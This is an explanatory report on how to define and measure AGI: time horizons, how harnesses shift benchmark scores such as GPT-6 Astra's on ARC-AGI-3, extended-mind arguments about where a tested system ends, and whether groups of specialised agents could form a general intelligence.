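where *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. If *h* is 8 hours, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing an 8-hour task, an 80 per cent chance with a 2-hour task and a 25 per cent chance with a 24-hour task. For a 99 per cent chance, the task would have to take a person less than five minutes.

Two agents with the same 50 per cent horizon can differ greatly in reliability. If β were half as large and *h* were still 8 hours, the agent would have at least an 80 per cent chance of success only on tasks of 30 minutes or less. An employer who can't easily check the work should therefore care more about the 80 per cent horizon than about the better-known 50 per cent one.

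### Estimates of time horizons

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had a 50 per cent horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After adding more tasks, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled faster since 2023, about every 131 days.

By then there were few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts that model's 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours. On the simplified curve, its 50 per cent horizon would be 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful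 available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's index of general capability, so it is much less certain than a measurement on tasks of that length.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

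### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. A horizon of 8 hours therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 8 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and some can run for much longer on tasks they never finish.

METR also requires each task to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily divide among several people. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Matching one payment to one invoice takes a person a minute or two, so the tireless agent would have a very short horizon despite its ten years of work.

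A model with a 50 per cent success rate may be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always completed could safely leave those to GPT-5, so it was more useful as an independent worker than a 50 per cent success rate suggests.

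The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model.

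Equal steps along the chart may not be equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for the history of the trend than for current models, which passed 30 minutes long ago.

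The biggest limitation of METR's measure for defining AGI is the kind of task it uses. Most of the original tasks involve software, and all have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found similar trends in other fields but very different time horizons, and agents did considerably worse when people judged their work as a whole. The tasks test whether an agent can set subgoals and work without step-by-step help, but not whether it can find out what needs doing, which is much of what people mean when they call a colleague independent.

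### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete less tidy work, the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. The table shows the success rates without human help, as Infobae reports them in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
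|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those for launching them, and 25 per cent of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis. It adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

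OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, and the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of the coding tasks, the overall success rate would be 52 per cent. If monitoring rose to three-quarters of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to about 66 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents more, which could make the measured improvement smaller than the real one.

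These results are well below what we would expect from METR's benchmark. If we assume that the two groups of tasks typically take 3 and 6 hours, the October figures fit the simplified curve with a 50 per cent horizon of about three hours. Naam calculates an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for similar data from Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

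Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR's testers are new to each task, and Naam notes that a specialist might do some tasks up to ten times faster. A task that takes one of OpenAI's researchers an hour might therefore take one of METR's testers a day. The rest of the gap probably comes from the messiness of real work. Naam is right that the benchmark is a poor guide to how long a researcher can leave an agent alone, but this doesn't make it wrong about the tasks it covers.

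People still chose most of the research directions. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one of them credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said one of his own ideas worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

An AI system can have a large effect with little autonomy. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely to staff using models as research assistants.

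### Whether AGI has to be independent

The best reason to require independence is that if a system does a whole task alone, its user can't be supplying the skill. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to tiny movements people made when it reached the right number. If the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong. A chatbot's user can give similar clues by rejecting bad answers until a good one appears.

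Human experts rely on help too, and a test of autonomy that deducted marks for every question a system asked would reward overconfidence. On such a test, an architect who guessed the client's budget would seem more independent than one who asked.

It makes more sense to look at the kind of help given. An architect who asks about the budget is missing a fact that no amount of skill would supply, but one who asks whether the roof will stay up is missing part of the skill. A version of Pfungst's method could test for this in AI. The agent would put its questions to someone who knows all the facts of the case but has no expertise in the work. If it does as well with this helper as with an expert, the expertise must be its own.

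An agent's ability is separate from its permission to act. Suppose a manager must approve every payment a bank's agent makes. The rule may be wise, and some proposals would make such oversight part of the definition of AGI, but the rule alone is no evidence about the agent's ability. The manager's decisions are better evidence. If she checks 1,000 payments carefully and finds nothing to change, the agent could have handled them alone. If she has to correct 200 of them, the agent depends on her judgement, and would still depend on it if the bank stopped requiring her approval.

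## Where the system being tested begins and ends

If the manager at the bank corrects 200 of the agent's 1,000 payments and misses no mistakes, the agent alone scores 80 per cent, and the agent and manager together score 100 per cent. An assessor therefore has to decide whether "the system" includes the manager before scoring it. The assessor also has to decide whether it includes the memory, tools and instructions that a harness adds to a model, which can change a score by tens of percentage points.

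### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra twice on the private games of ARC-AGI-3, changing only the harness. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning between requests. When the record gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which OpenAI calls *compaction*.

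ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rough cost, Standard | Rough cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
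| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The familiar figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best in each column. Extra effort made little difference when Astra kept its earlier reasoning, but a large difference when it lost that reasoning, probably because the model had to work out the game again before each move. Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning turned off than with low reasoning, possibly because a model with its private reasoning turned off does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

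OpenAI had noticed the problem with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol kept reinterpreting the game from scratch. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its past moves as well as its past reasoning. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

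ARC Prize had reasons to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build them around three of the public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. A score like 97.1 per cent partly measures how well the human designers understood that kind of game. In his response to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet therefore rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

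Retained reasoning and compaction are on the permitted side of this line, so 99.9 per cent is a legitimate score. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as the model's score, and a reader might compare it with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the private games in the official harness. That comparison would combine the effects of changing the model and changing the harness. Without OpenAI's memory features, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

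The same caution applies to later results. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model. In November 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, such figures may come from either harness.

### Which comparison with people is fair

The Standard score measures how well Astra plays when it must write down everything it will need later. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter score measures how well Astra plays with the kind of memory it has in OpenAI's products.

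ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A human version of the Standard harness would erase a player's memory of their thoughts after every key press and hand back whatever they had written down. Most people would probably do badly, but we would not conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The Provider Adapter score is therefore fairer to compare with human results, although the model's record of its reasoning may be more complete than a person's memory.

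ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. A fair human comparison for Astra in this harness would be a programmer with a laptop rather than a member of the public who can only press a few buttons.

Neither score compares Astra with the average player, because the human baseline leaves out people who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. Both of Astra's best scores are higher, but they come from the private games, and it isn't clear which set is harder. The technical report describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder.

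### How much harnesses usually matter

Astra's gap of 37 points is unusually large, but smaller gaps are common. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. People read the same score as a fact about the model, a sign of progress in the field or a prediction of a product's performance, but only the last of these is about the combination of model and harness that was tested.

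Other evidence suggests that the choice between good harnesses matters less than the choice of model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7 per cent and differences between harnesses 0.3 per cent. The last two shares look small because each result is a single success or failure. If about half the attempts succeeded, a model's success rate would typically differ from the average by about eight percentage points, and a harness's by just under three. The harness had a bigger effect on cost, since one model used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found that, on investment banking tasks, the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

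*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites similar figures for Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses and by 16.8 points across twelve models. Most of those scores came from single runs, so some of the 4.9-point difference may be due to chance. The paper also finds that a harness that helps one model may make another perform worse. An average over several models can hide this, because the gains and losses cancel out.

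The choice of harness can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on which models are best, with higher scores meaning more agreement. The score was 0.85 for one benchmark and 0.15 for another, though the second estimate is very uncertain. A harness probably makes the most difference when it leaves out something the model needs or connects badly to the test. In one experiment described in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the same harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

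### The extended mind

Philosophers disagreed about where a thinking system ends long before anyone built a harness. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known case for a wide boundary. One of its examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning the shape in the imagination takes about a second. If a brain implant turned shapes as fast as the button does, we would call its work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should be treated differently when it does the same job.

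Clark and Chalmers's general rule, now known as the *parity principle*, is that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it thinking inside the head.

They then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her. Four features make his case a clear one:

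- He rarely acts without the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last of these is necessary. One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook, whereas we take our brains everywhere. They answer that Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk, and that what matters is whether the information is usually there when needed.

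### The objection that helping is not belonging

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply that Clark and others commit a *coupling-constitution fallacy* by inferring from a thing's close interaction with a mind that it is part of that mind. They illustrate the fallacy with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, the nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle, but they aren't part of it.

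Adams and Aizawa think we need to know what makes a process cognitive. They propose that it must involve *non-derived content*, which is meaning that doesn't come from convention. The word "dog" means what it does because English speakers use it that way, but a pattern of neurons represents something without any such convention. They add that the brain handles information in its own way, which is why it can recognise faces and a DVD player can't. In their view, nothing outside the brain currently meets both conditions.

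Clark (2006) replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the two sides have largely misunderstood each other, and that Adams and Aizawa's positive theory threatens the extended mind only when combined with implausible extra claims. Clark had also pointed out that we can picture overlapping circles to solve a problem in logic, although the meaning of the overlap is a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the mental image need not get its meaning from a convention, even if circles on paper do.

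Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. This seems right, because the parity principle depends on what a thing does, not just on how closely it is connected. Adams and Aizawa claim that, by Clark's reasoning, a rock that someone always carried and trusted would be part of their memory. But a plain rock stores no addresses, so it doesn't do what Otto's notebook does. The objection is more persuasive about what counts as doing the same job, because the notebook and Inga's memory both supply an address, but human memory also fades, distorts things and links one idea to another.

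A test of capability can avoid much of this dispute, because Otto can find the museum with his notebook whether or not the notebook is part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa could accept that, since their argument is about which processes are cognitive. The dispute matters more when someone sees the system find an address and infers that the model remembers it.

### Notes, calculators, search engines and copies

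Astra's notes in the Standard harness closely resemble Otto's notebook. The model writes them, receives them from the harness at every turn, and relies on them to carry out its plans. By Clark and Chalmers's standards, both of Astra's scores belong to a model with an external memory, and the memory is worse in one case. Adams and Aizawa would probably exclude notes in ordinary English because their meaning comes from convention. Some of Astra's notes are harder to classify because Astra wrote them in its own shorthand, which no community had agreed on.

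The philosopher Brie Gertler divides Clark and Chalmers's argument into two halves, one about processes and one about beliefs. A calculator supplies a process. If a harness always provides a calculator, the natural unit to test is the model with the calculator, which can multiply large numbers even if the model alone can't. The model still has to work out which numbers to multiply. Any people it is compared with should have calculators too.

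The case for including a search engine is weaker. Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of their conditions for counting as part of a person's memory, because most users haven't already accepted what is on it and shouldn't trust it automatically. A tester can still include a search engine when assessing a product that always comes with one, but ARC Prize turns web search off, partly because searches could leak the private games.

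The two philosophical views differ in another way over copies of a model. A copy has exactly the same kind of inner workings as the original, so it meets Adams and Aizawa's conditions if the original does. But that doesn't make it part of the original, just as one identical twin isn't part of the other. Clark and Chalmers allow one person's beliefs to lie partly in another's head if there is enough trust, reliance and access, as might happen in a couple where one partner remembers all the names. Whichever view is right, a model that hands work to 1,000 copies should be compared with a team.

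The boundary also moves over time. Outsiders first got models to write out their reasoning before answering, and OpenAI later built the technique into its model o1. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas in harnesses will also be built into models, so a future "model alone" may include what testers now treat as extra help.

### Answers by telephone

Suppose a woman can answer any question, whether on tax law or heart surgery, because she secretly telephones one of 500 experts and repeats the answer. If we judged her only by her answers, we would conclude that she knows more than anyone alive.

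She trusts the experts, relies on them and can always reach them. If that were enough to make their knowledge part of her extended mind, she would already believe everything the 500 experts know about their subjects, including things she has never heard of. This is a good reason to keep Clark and Chalmers's last condition, that the person must have consciously accepted the information at some point in the past. Otto accepted each address before he wrote it down, but she never did this with the experts' knowledge.

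Adams and Maher offer another way to tell such cases apart, holding that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means and claims. A woman who only repeats experts' answers won't notice if one of them gives the wrong dose of a drug. But if she asks another expert, sees that the two disagree and calls both back, the system has some way to correct itself, and she is doing part of the thinking.

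A company could sell a model that worked like this, passing every question to a hidden specialist. If the specialists were people, the service wouldn't be wholly artificial. If they were narrow programs, the whole service might be an AGI by a capability criterion, although the model that answered the customer would not be one. An outside tester might be unable to tell what was producing the answers, so a test run through the company's interface strictly assesses the service. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model may be using its own tools behind the interface through which ARC Prize reaches it.

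### Removing and replacing parts

Removing part of a system and seeing what it can no longer do can help show where an ability comes from, but it isn't enough on its own. Clark and Chalmers use this idea when they note that a person's competence drops without the outside aid, just as it would without part of the brain. But cutting the woman's telephone line would also leave her unable to answer anything, even though the line holds no knowledge of heart surgery.

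Replacing a part is more informative. If the woman uses a different telephone line, she answers as well as before, so the line supplies no expertise. A clerk who only looks up the right number and repeats the answer could then take her place. If she gets 90 out of 100 questions right and the clerk gets 88, nearly all the ability is in the experts. If the clerk gets only 50, the woman's choice of questions and her judgement of the answers must matter a great deal. The replacement has to lack the skill being investigated, because someone equally shrewd would do as well as she did even if shrewdness were essential.

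The method fails when several parts are each necessary. Suppose 40 questions need both a heart specialist and a kidney specialist. Replacing either with a layperson loses all 40, so the losses add up to 80 for only 40 questions. Giving each specialist credit for 20 would fix the total, but the ability belongs to the pair, since neither can answer any of the questions alone. The opposite problem arises when parts duplicate each other. If two heart specialists know the same things, removing either one doesn't lower the score, so each would wrongly appear to contribute nothing.

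Astra's result depended on both the model and its preserved reasoning. Removing the preserved reasoning lowered its best score from 99.9 to 62.7 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with the same two features, though on different games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore wrong to credit only the harness. The 62.7 per cent score also doesn't isolate the model's own ability. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the score may have fallen partly because the model was working in unfamiliar conditions.

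Replacing the model can also show that a score measures almost nothing about it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes harnesses that take every critical step and leave the model to fill in blanks, so different models get the same score. Scores differed when the model had to do everything, but the weakest models might have failed only because they couldn't copy out the final records, so testers couldn't tell whether those models had also made bad decisions.

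### Results from several systems

A claim that one system is an AGI needs evidence about that system. The AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution within days of the claims that AGI had arrived with Astra, but a more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but not that Astra could have found it.

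The same mistake is possible with a single model. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the run at high effort, but the finding that it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels came from the run at max effort, which scored 98.6 per cent. The difference hardly matters here, but it would if a company reported a model's best result in mathematics with a code tool, its best in law with a search engine and its best in games with neither, and no single set-up did well at all three. Even if each result were genuine, the company wouldn't have shown that any one system was general.

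The company could fix this by adding a program that chooses the right set-up for each task. The program and all the set-ups would then be one system, and testers could give it every task without telling it which set-up to use. If it did well on all of them, the results would all count as that one system's, even if every part of it was narrow.

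## General intelligence in groups of AI agents

Narrow agents from many companies might also form a general system without an overall designer, if they could find one another and divide up work. *Patchwork AGI* is general capability that arises from coordination among agents, none of which is general alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI could plausibly appear in this form first, but that safety research has concentrated on single powerful systems.

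### How a patchwork could become general

The argument starts with specialisation. Agents that run on the same model may have different tools, and a harness that suits one kind of work can make an agent worse at others. These differences produce many agents with complementary skills.

Cost also gives developers a reason to build specialised models, because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks and businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Fable 5 kept 96 per cent of its performance at 46 per cent of the cost when it planned the work and left the rest to agents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 is also a generalist, so this is better evidence for delegation than for specialisation.

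Delegation lets a group of agents do tasks that no member could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a group writing a financial report. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The planner then combines the results.

Agents have to communicate in order to delegate. Protocols such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol give them a standard way to find and use each other's skills and tools, and Tomašev and colleagues think these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents remains expensive, general capability will emerge slowly. It could emerge suddenly if connecting them becomes nearly free or someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks.

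The agents in the financial example differ mainly in their tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code might also be able to write the report, so the example shows a division of labour but not necessarily an ability unique to groups.

### Signs that a group has become general

Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by its *collective capabilities*, which are abilities that a group has and none of its members has alone. The group must routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. They suggest monitoring three things:

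- how complex a task the most capable groups can complete
- how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability
- whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

The clusters are weaker evidence of general intelligence than the other two, because a cluster of agents that trades advertising space could be stable and active for years and still be narrow.

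The meaning of "alone" is also unclear. If 100 agents finish a project in a week, one of them might finish it in two years, so whether the group has a collective capability depends on the deadline. The group would also stop being a patchwork AGI if one member became general, even though it would lose no ability.

Tomašev and colleagues describe patchwork AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than an entity. That makes it hard to test, because a tester would need somewhere to submit tasks and a rule about which agents may help.

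### From the society of mind to group agents

Marvin Minsky's "society of mind" held that intelligence emerges from interacting agents, as Kim, Lai and colleagues note in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). Minsky's agents were parts of one mind, but in 2019 Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to whole AI systems. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many services with limited tasks than from a single agent.

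A collection of services need not have goals or beliefs of its own. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups do, and call them *group agents*. Suppose three agents at a bank vote on whether an applicant has a steady income and whether she has a good record of repaying debts. The bank lends only if both are true. The first agent thinks both are true, the second thinks only the income is steady, and the third thinks only the repayment record is good. Each claim gets two votes, so a group that follows its votes will lend the money. This decision makes sense given the group's own judgements, even though two of its three members would refuse the loan.

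AI systems might form group agents more easily than people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, so a company of AI agents might need fewer layers of management. A market of agents can also produce impressive results, but a group agent is easier to assess because someone can give it a task and hold it responsible for the answer.

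### When specialists beat a generalist

Suppose a group consists of specialists who succeed at 95 per cent of tasks in their own field and 20 per cent of tasks outside it. If *r* is the share of tasks that go to the right specialist, the group's success rate is

0.95r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.75r

The group succeeds 95 per cent of the time with perfect routing and 65 per cent of the time when *r* is 0.6. It beats a generalist that succeeds at 80 per cent of all tasks only if *r* is above 0.8, and a 90 per cent generalist only if *r* is above 0.93.

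Routing tasks to the right specialist can take a lot of intelligence. A patient with chest pain may need a heart specialist or only an antacid, and whoever decides has to know some medicine. Specialists can help by sending back tasks they recognise aren't theirs. If the router is right 80 per cent of the time, and specialists send back half of the misdirected tasks, which are then rerouted correctly, the share of tasks that reach the right specialist (*r*) rises to 90 per cent.

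When a project has several parts, handovers between specialists can remove most of the group's advantage. Suppose a project needs three specialists in turn and *r* is 0.9. Each part then succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time, and if the parts are independent, the whole project succeeds 67 per cent of the time. The generalist, at 80 per cent per part, would complete it 51 per cent of the time. But if each of the two handovers loses something essential one time in ten, the group's rate falls to 54 per cent.

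### A formal argument for groups

In *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove that groups of specialists have a large advantage over a single model. Their first argument concerns what they call the *average trap*. A single model's settings have to minimise the average error over all its tasks, while each specialist's settings can be the best ones for a single task.

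Suppose a model has one adjustable setting, and two equally common tasks have ideal settings of 0 and 2. If the error on each task is the square of the distance from its ideal setting, the best compromise is 1, which gives an error of 1 on both tasks. Two specialist models, one set to 0 and the other to 2, would make no error on their own tasks.

A real model has billions of settings and can respond differently to different inputs, so it can translate Finnish and add numbers without compromising between the two. The proof assumes that each task has different best settings, but a large network may have many equally good settings for a task, including some that are also good for the others. The paper's next argument even assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data perfectly, and such a model would not have to compromise between tasks, at least on that data.

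The next argument is that specialists need less data than a single model. The *dimension* of a task is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe an input. Liao and colleagues estimate that with *N* training examples, a single model's error shrinks like N^(−1/D), where *D* is the dimension of all the tasks together, and a specialist's error shrinks like N^(−1/d), where *d* is the dimension of its own task. If *D* is 20 and *d* is 4, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for the specialist and about a million times as much for the single model.

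This comparison unfairly favours the specialists. Liao and colleagues assume that real tasks occupy only small, simple regions of the space of possible inputs. They apply this assumption to the specialists but require the single model to learn the entire space. A single model trained on examples from those regions doesn't need to learn the rest either.

They also calculate the expected harm from bad routing, which is the chance of choosing the wrong agent multiplied by the harm that mistake does. Both increase with the number of agents. For a router that is itself a neural network, the limit they derive on the error rate doubles when the number of agents quadruples. They conclude that there is a best number of agents, large enough to allow specialisation but small enough for the router to choose well. This is plausible, but in their formula the specialists' total error also grows in proportion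 to the number of agents. The formula therefore favours a single agent unless dividing the work further makes each agent's task simpler.

Finally, the paper considers agents that pass work to one another, and recommends adding checks after long chains of handoffs and before critical decisions. According to its theorem, a well-designed group will learn faster than a single model. Because the paper attributes the failures of existing groups to poor design, the theorem doesn't help predict whether a particular group will do better.

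### Single models have become broader

Both papers start from the weaknesses of individual models. Liao and colleagues observe that no single model is best on every benchmark, and Tomašev and colleagues cite time horizons of under three hours on software tasks. Time horizons have since grown several times longer. Anthropic described Fable 5 as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it tested. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems about black holes and coordinated more than 1,000 agents that built a prototype operating system in eight days.

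Fable 5, the best model at nearly everything, could still do only about 16 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the case for a patchwork AGI depends on its members remaining narrow, and they are becoming less so. In the routing example, once the generalist reaches 95 per cent, the specialists offer no advantage even with perfect routing, except possibly a lower price.

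Price alone may keep groups of agents in use. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, Anthropic recommends starting work with Opus 5.5 and bringing in the more expensive Fable 5.2 as an adviser on difficult tasks. But both models are broad, and if such models become general, a group of them will be a team of AGIs rather than a set of narrower systems that are general only in combination.

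### An archipelago of experts

Some critics would not call a collection of specialists intelligent even if it could do everything. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell distinguish having many capabilities from having intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, a single idea that explains gravity, electric forces and the fading of sound. In their view, adding capabilities one by one produces only "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

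Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human thinking would fail this test. In one experiment he describes, people read about a general who splits his army and sends it to a fortress along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it when they weren't told the story was relevant.

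Experts are often inflexible too. Chess masters remember real positions much better than other people, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a huge stock of specific patterns. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, it should also count in an "archipelago of experts", an artificial system of millions of specialised modules with little connecting them.

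This is a good reason not to require deep unifying principles, but a weaker argument that the archipelago would be generally intelligent, because a person has more than expertise. An accountant who struggles with a new tax law can still learn it, and can also cook dinner and comfort a friend. When the experimenters told people to use the story about the general, between 76 and 100 per cent at least partly solved the tumour problem. People could apply an idea from one field to another once they knew it was relevant, which isolated modules could not do. The archipelago would also fail a definition based on learning unless it had some way to add a module for an unfamiliar task, however many tasks it could already do.

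### A coordination layer

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, thinks that what is missing is control over the modules. He describes a language model as a store of patterns that works quickly and automatically, like what psychologists call System 1. AGI would also need something like System 2, the slow and deliberate kind of thinking. Chang divides this coordination layer into four levels:

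- *Semantic anchoring* uses instructions and examples to bring out the right patterns.
- *Trace–answer verification* checks whether the reasoning supports the answer.
- *Persistence* records decisions and the reasons for them, so that the system can go back and change them.
- *Governance* coordinates the agents and decides when to answer, revise or refuse.

Chang gives the formula S = ρ − d − γ log k for anchoring, where ρ is how strongly the examples support the intended pattern, d is how unstable the model's response is, k is the number of examples and γ is the penalty for adding more. The model follows the pattern with the highest S. When Chang showed leading models two sums in which a minus sign meant plus, all of them changed their answer for 8 − 3 from 5 to 11.

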